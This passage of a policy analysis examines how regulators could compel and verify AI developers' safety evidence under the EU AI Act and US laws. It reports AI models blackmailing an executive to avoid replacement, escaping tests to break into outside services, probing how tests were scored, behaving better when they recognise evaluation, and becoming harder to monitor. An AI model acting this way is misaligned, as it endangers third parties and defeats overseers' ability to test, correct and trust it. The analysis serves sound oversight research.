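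| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat the safeguards; results of misalignment tests | Reveals weaknesses to attackers or to misaligned models; may embarrass the company |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; response to worrying behaviour | May discourage honest self-examination; lets a company excuse weak practices by pointing to worse ones elsewhere |

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing general summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They want a report after any significant change in internal use and at least every 90 days. If a company can't provide everything, they would prioritise four items: which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it would respond to them, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards it uses, and how much of the training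 process human experts review.

Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the number of active internal deployments but gave it lower priority. For a regulator that does not know what evidence exists, a list of models may be the most valuable item, because it shows what else to ask for. It might also take little extra work, since Charnock and colleagues expect developers to compile an inventory anyway when they set up their reporting.

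Verification is harder. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks, but think it has little incentive to mislead because a written report could later be used against it. That deterrent works only if somebody discovers the truth. They also report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. A regulator reading Anthropic's own description of its safeguards would probably not have learned of them.

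### Developers who do not know what their systems did

A developer can't report an escape that it hasn't noticed. According to ECO, Virkkunen said in Lisbon that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, and that this wasn't only a problem at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Whistleblowers cannot help when nobody inside the company knows about a problem. Victims may notice it first, as Hugging Face did, so they also need somewhere to report it. The Commission's Compliance Tool may serve that purpose, since Financial Express describes it as open to users who suspect a breach.

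Deadlines for reporting incidents can give companies a reason not to look for them. Signatories of the EU's code of practice have between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity. If the deadline runs from the moment the company learns of the incident, a company can avoid it by not searching its logs. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring developers to keep continuous, auditable records of their systems. A law could also require developers to search those records after every hacking test. A developer that didn't search would then break the law, and a regulator wouldn't have to prove what the developer knew.

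A developer may not report an incident even when it knows about it. Soares writes that Brussels admitted OpenAI had failed to file a required report about a May incident in which its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

### Developers and records abroad

The AI Act covers companies that place models on the EU market, even if they are established elsewhere. Under Article 54, a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before placing a model on the market. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation available to the AI Office. That documentation concerns models for the EU market, so the logs of a California developer's unreleased model may never reach the EU.

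Storing a record abroad doesn't necessarily protect it from disclosure. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), two French aircraft makers faced a lawsuit over a crash in Iowa and argued that French law forbade them to hand over evidence. The Supreme Court held that an American court can order a company within its jurisdiction to produce evidence despite such a law, although judges should consider the other country's interests.

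A European judge has taken a similar approach. In April 2024 the Commission inspected the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded employees' emails stored in China. Nuctech objected that complying could break Chinese law. That August the president of the General Court refused to suspend the demand. The order was only interim, and the Commission was using a foreign subsidies law that lets it inspect companies, a power the AI Act doesn't give it over model developers.

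These rulings matter only if the authority has a way to enforce them against the company. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's penalties, so a developer with no European customers, staff or property could ignore a European Union fine.

A foreign government may also intervene. ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz* reports that an EU official admitted to AFP that an American export stop could again delay ENISA's access to models. An official also told AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States influences how it enforces the act. An agreement between the EU and the United States on sharing safety evidence would help more than a larger fine when their demands on a developer conflict.

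### The withheld logs

The developer's third argument was that the law applies only to models on the market. How well it works depends on the law.

| Law or bill | Does the argument defeat the demand? | Could officials get the logs? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Unsettled; it has a good chance if the developer only tests the model and never releases it | Yes, if the act applies |
| California's SB 53 | No | Only with another power, such as a subpoena |
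| New York's RAISE Act | No, though the developer could dispute the link to New York | Only with a subpoena or new regulations |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Probably not, if internal research counts as use in interstate commerce | Perhaps, but with no effective sanction while the model stays inside |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No | Yes, for the largest developers |
| FTC's consumer-protection powers | No | Yes, if the demand relates to an unfair or deceptive practice |

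In the example, the developer is testing the model, and there is no sign that employees use it for their work. Article 2(8) therefore supports the developer, and the Commission would have to persuade a court that the escape ended the exemption.

The AI Office might be able to avoid that dispute if the developer already sells other models in the EU and monitors them with the same software. The office could then request the logs as evidence of whether the software works, but it would have to explain the connection in its request. If the developer later released the escaped model in the EU, the office could ask for the logs to check the company's risk assessment, but by then the information could be months old.

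If neither hacked organisation had noticed the break-in, the authority might have depended on the employee who opened the alert two days late to learn of it. SB 53 would probably count that employee as safety staff, but it protects a report only if the employee reasonably believes that the company has broken the act or is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. An employee who saw that the model had injured nobody might not feel sure enough to report the break-in.

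## Whether the body can understand, trust and protect what it receives

Suppose that employee does report the break-in, and the authority obtains the logs. The case for compelling developers assumes that such evidence will improve public decisions, which is doubtful if it proves less than it appears to or nobody at the authority can interpret it. A leak could also leave the public worse off than before.

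### What a test result can prove

Developers design and run most of the tests on their own models. They choose the tasks, decide how long the model may work on them and judge when they have tested enough. An authority that receives only the results has to rely on those choices, even if every figure is accurate.

Some risks don't have an agreed testing method yet. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, gives loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up its own development) as examples. OpenAI wants CAISI, the American government's testing centre, to develop the methods with developers. Khan accepts that officials need the industry's expertise, but wants the public body to publish the methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say, because companies that shape a benchmark would otherwise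 influence what the law treats as dangerous.

Even well-designed tests may be unable to support some important safety claims, according to Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Their argument has four premises:

1. Laws and official guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, won't escape control and can't cause a catastrophe.
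2. The available evidence is mostly behavioural, meaning that it records what a model does when someone tests it.
3. A model that hides a property during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had it.
4. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, isn't mature enough to fill the gap.

They conclude that governments are accepting "fragile assurance". A safety claim is fragile, even if it is true, when an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions or when the claim goes beyond its evidence.

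Seth and Sankarapu's premise about what laws demand is open to dispute. They surveyed 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents but checked only four against the primary text. California's SB 53, for example, makes large developers assess and report catastrophic risks but does not make them prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu partly allow for this by separating what a law accepts from what an outsider can verify. A developer could therefore comply fully without settling whether its model is safe, and officials might mistake its report for proof.

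Another objection is that a safety case, a structured argument that combines many varied tests, can show that a hidden danger is unlikely enough for a decision to be made, as it does in aviation. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail, and physics limits what an aircraft can do. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has an ability, or to measure bias. Their "cannot" still seems slightly too strong for hidden objectives, since a model would have to conceal them in every test, including any that it mistook for real use. But testers can't tell how much reassurance a hundred clean results provide unless they know how often the model recognised that it was being tested.

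### Models that recognise tests

Some models recognise tests and behave differently when they do. Lynch and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Seth and Sankarapu cite, put models in an invented company where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only about 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The scenario was artificial, and a model's comments about its situation may not reveal what caused its behaviour. Even so, the gap is large enough that a low rate of misconduct in tests is a poor estimate of the rate in real use.

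The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently trying to find out how their test was scored, and they could hardly have tried that without recognising that it was a test. A dangerous result is still informative when a model knows it is being tested, because breaking into a network during a test shows that the model is capable of doing so.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that disclosure stops being the right remedy once models can detect evaluations and adjust to them. Rost contrasts such models with COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is opaque because its maker keeps the method secret, so a court could solve the problem by ordering disclosure. Rost thinks a frontier model would remain opaque even with full access to its weights and training logs.

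His comparison covers six forms of oversight, and he warns that it can't separate the effect of more capable AI from the effect of weaker institutions. The argument also applies much better to predictions than to past events. A regulator can use logs to establish when an alert arrived and how long staff took to open it, even though it may not be able to use them to establish how a model will behave next year.

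### What logs, access and repeated tests add

| Evidence | What it adds to a written report | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | Failed attempts, the time and tools the model had, and any comments it made about being tested | What would have happened in tests that nobody ran |
| Repeats of the developer's tests | Whether an independent tester gets the same result | Whether the test measures the right thing |
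| New tests on the model | Abilities and weaknesses that the developer didn't look for | Behaviour that the model hides during tests |
| Access to internal activity | Signs of deception that don't appear in the output | Whether testers have interpreted those signs correctly |

Repeating a developer's test addresses only one of the two causes of fragile assurance. If the authority gets the same result, outsiders can trust that the developer reported it honestly, but the model may have hidden an ability from both testers.

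Internal activity is more promising. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal signals, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Another study found that some models' internal tendency to refuse dropped sharply partway through their reasoning, before anything appeared in the output.

Seth and Sankarapu say that outside evaluators lack the access they need for this work. The European Commission has better access, because its regulation of July 2026 lets it request a model's weights and inspect the model's internal state. Its main difficulty would be finding people who can use that access.

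Evidence from inside a model can also mislead. A probe can give consistent results without measuring anything that makes the model safe, and Seth and Sankarapu consider this the strongest objection to their proposal. They also warn that a developer could train a model to satisfy a probe. They would therefore combine three kinds of evidence: a probe, an experiment that disables parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. The verifier would use its own test examples, and an independent body would set the minimum scores. But the verifier would follow the developer's published code, so a flaw in that code could affect all three results.

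An authority may sometimes need to know only whether the developer's controls would contain a model with hidden objectives, not whether the model has them. Seth and Sankarapu treat these as separate questions that both need answers. The question about controls is easier to investigate with ordinary records, such as monitoring alerts and staff responses. But those records may become less useful. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

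### Enough people to read the evidence

In July 2026 the EU's AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that most of the safety team have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups urging the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement.

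Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office has 72, on a generous count that includes both its safety and compliance teams. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which would bring the total to 110 if everyone hired worked on these models. Soares notes that the expansion depends on the EU's 2027 budget, although AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described it as already happening.

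Recruitment has fallen short before. *Answer for question E-001868/25* (Virkkunen, 2025) gave a target of 202 full-time posts by the end of 2025. If that target covered the whole AI Office, the office was still more than 50 posts short seven months after the deadline. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the office had no head of AI safety from its creation in June 2024 until December 2025. *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times) reports that the office has since filled another senior gap by appointing Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser.

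Britain's AI Security Institute started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also credited its freedom from much of the usual government bureaucracy. At least two AI Office employees moved to the institute in 2025. The budgets aren't perfectly comparable, because the institute tests models and does research but doesn't have to enforce a law.

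The AI Office's staffing looks less alarming given how few companies it has to watch. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so a safety team of 38 could assign seven or eight people to each. But those people would also need a great deal of computing power to search the logs, as OpenAI did when it reviewed its own records after the Medicare breach. OpenAI's models might miss something in OpenAI's logs, so an authority that used them would do better to use a competitor's models as well.

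### Specialists who come from the laboratories

Salaries are a large part of the hiring problem. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* says that the EU's rigid pay scales make it hard to match what AI companies offer. Khan makes a similar point about CAISI. Testing a model is cheap compared with training one, so recruiting experts whom the industry also wants is the harder task.

Khan argues that a credible evaluator has to hire people who have worked at frontier laboratories, since hardly anyone else has the expertise. They can be very useful to a regulator because they know which records a laboratory keeps and where a summary is likely to be vague. But they may also have friends at their former employer or own shares in it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to list on the stock market, which could make those shares much easier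 to sell. A former employee who still owned shares would have a direct financial interest in a mild report.

Hopes of a future job are harder to police. An evaluator who plans to apply to a developer next year may hesitate to accuse it of hiding evidence, and doesn't have to declare a job that nobody has offered yet. Khan recommends rules on when staff must withdraw from a case and how long they must wait before joining a developer. OpenAI's framework proposes fast hiring and temporary "tours of duty" in government but doesn't include such safeguards. Specialists may not join the government if they would have to wait a year before returning to industry. Paying them during the waiting period would help, though it would strain a small budget.

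### Public experts and private auditors

The European Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. Under its regulation, it must consider any contracts they have had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. It also considers shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before. Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. The developer can object with reasons, and the Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt.

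These rules leave a lot to the Commission's judgment. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify anyone, which may be sensible when so few people are qualified. The article on experts also sets no waiting period before an expert can take a job with the developer.

A private auditor has a more obvious conflict of interest, because the company it audits chooses it and pays its fees. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Industrial plants there hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and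 the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect was due to payment alone. A chimney is also much easier to recheck than a model. Still, legislators could easily copy the central fund and the random assignment. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the regulations on licensed verification organisations could include both.

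There is a good case for private auditors. OpenAI argues that a strong system needs several sources of expertise instead of one gatekeeper, and one evaluator's mistake is indeed more likely to be noticed if others examine the same model. Private firms can pay market salaries and hire quickly as the number of models grows. A new administration also can't dismiss them the way the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board.

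Khan replies that governments usually rely on private assessors when there are too many companies for officials to examine, and that about five laboratories is not too many. Government assessors would avoid the conflict over fees and could work with classified information. She accepts that a mixture of government and private assessors may become reasonable as companies release more versions and use more models internally. Qualified private auditors are also scarce, so a law that required audits next year might produce reports from firms still learning to audit.

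A mixed system seems best for now. Government specialists would handle serious incidents and tests that need secret information, while private auditors would do routine checks. The regulator would assign the auditors and collect their fees.

### Taking custody or inspecting on site

Anyone who stole a model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. An authority that collected weights from several developers would be a more attractive target than any single company, and hazardous test results could also draw attackers. Under its regulation, the European Commission must check an outside expert's security arrangements before appointing the expert, who must maintain them throughout the appointment.

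The authority could avoid holding weights by inspecting the model on the developer's premises. The developer would then supply the computers and might be able to watch what the inspectors tried, although the Commission can require it to switch off logging. Access could also end during an investigation if the developer's government intervened, as the US government did when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models.

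If the authority held the weights, it could repeat a test years later and compare several versions of a model. It would need secure computers powerful enough to run them, and Khan describes acquiring classified computing as a substantial project in itself. Moving the weights would also create another copy to protect.

A possible compromise is a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that can run agreed tests on a model without letting the tester copy the weights. Seth and Sankarapu think some of their checks are already feasible this way on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They consider the method impractical for now above 405 billion, because the protection slows the computer too much. It therefore probably can't be used yet on the largest frontier models.

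Test results need protection even if the weights stay with the developer. If a researcher identifies which part of a model makes it refuse dangerous requests, an attacker who obtains that result learns which part to disable.

The authority should usually take a copy of the logs but leave the weights where they are. A developer has a commercial reason to preserve the weights of a model it still uses, but it could lose or delete old logs without harming its business. For a retired model, the authority could order the developer to keep the weights until the investigation ends.

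### Governments that need the companies they regulate

A developer gains some bargaining power when a government wants to buy its services, attract its data centres or use its best models to protect public networks. In May 2026 the main political groups in the European Parliament warned about Europe's dependence on foreign companies for advanced models such as Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. AP notes that the EU also relies heavily on American software from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

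It is harder to show that this dependence has weakened a particular demand for evidence. The closest thing to a documented case comes from a New York Times investigation based on more than 20 interviews. As Uuk summarises it, fears about competitiveness slowed implementation of the AI Act, and the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to strengthen regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. This is evidence of caution about the law in general, but it doesn't show that officials withdrew or softened a request to a developer.

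The EU official who told AFP that dependence on the United States influences enforcement gave more direct testimony but no specific example. The long wait for Mythos is also weak evidence, because the Commission had no power to compel access in the spring and Washington was withholding its approval.

Some events, though, suggest that the Commission has not given in to American pressure. After it fined Google in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. The Commission still sent its first formal requests to AI developers a month later, and asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more in November. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that Washington might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, but he was predicting the American reaction, which is not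 evidence that the Commission has yielded.

Slow enforcement can also have more ordinary causes, such as a shortage of staff, which would produce much the same delays as a fear of retaliation. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. According to Uuk, he blamed working methods that don't suit such a fast-moving technology.

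The lack of a proven case isn't very reassuring, because an official who decides not to draft a demand may leave no record of the decision. Legislators could require the authority to decide within a fixed time after a serious incident whether to make a formal demand, and to publish its reasons if it doesn't. Officials could still give weak reasons, but courts, journalists and members of parliament could then challenge them.

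Competition between developers reduces the power of any one of them. For example, OpenAI offered the Commission a similar model while Anthropic was holding back Mythos. But a regulator may go easier on a company that has been generous to it.

### The withheld logs

If the authority obtained all four thousand pages, the alert that sat unread for two days would be one of the easier things to find. An official with little technical training could compare the time the software raised it with the time someone opened it. A specialist should still check whether the model had been able to alter the records, since it had already broken into other systems. The hacked organisations' own logs would help.

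The authority would find it harder to work out why the model escaped. The model's generated text might suggest that it mistook the outside systems for part of the exercise, and the developer could argue that it would never attack anyone in normal use. The authority could repeat the test, but the model might recognise it and behave differently, so the developer wouldn't be proved right if the model didn't escape again.

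The expert best qualified to read a developer's logs might have left that developer eight months earlier. Under the EU's rules, the Commission would have to consider that connection but could still appoint the expert. The Commission would be wise to have a second expert without ties to the company check the work.

The authority's government might be using the developer's models to find flaws in public networks, and a minister might prefer to delay a formal demand until the developer had renewed the government's access. A fixed deadline would at least require the authority to record a decision to wait.

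The logs would also affect how the authority should handle the newspaper's request. The earlier alert would show officials that the ten-page summary was wrong to say that staff stopped the model within an hour of the first alert. If officials released the summary without a correction, they would help spread a false account of the escape.
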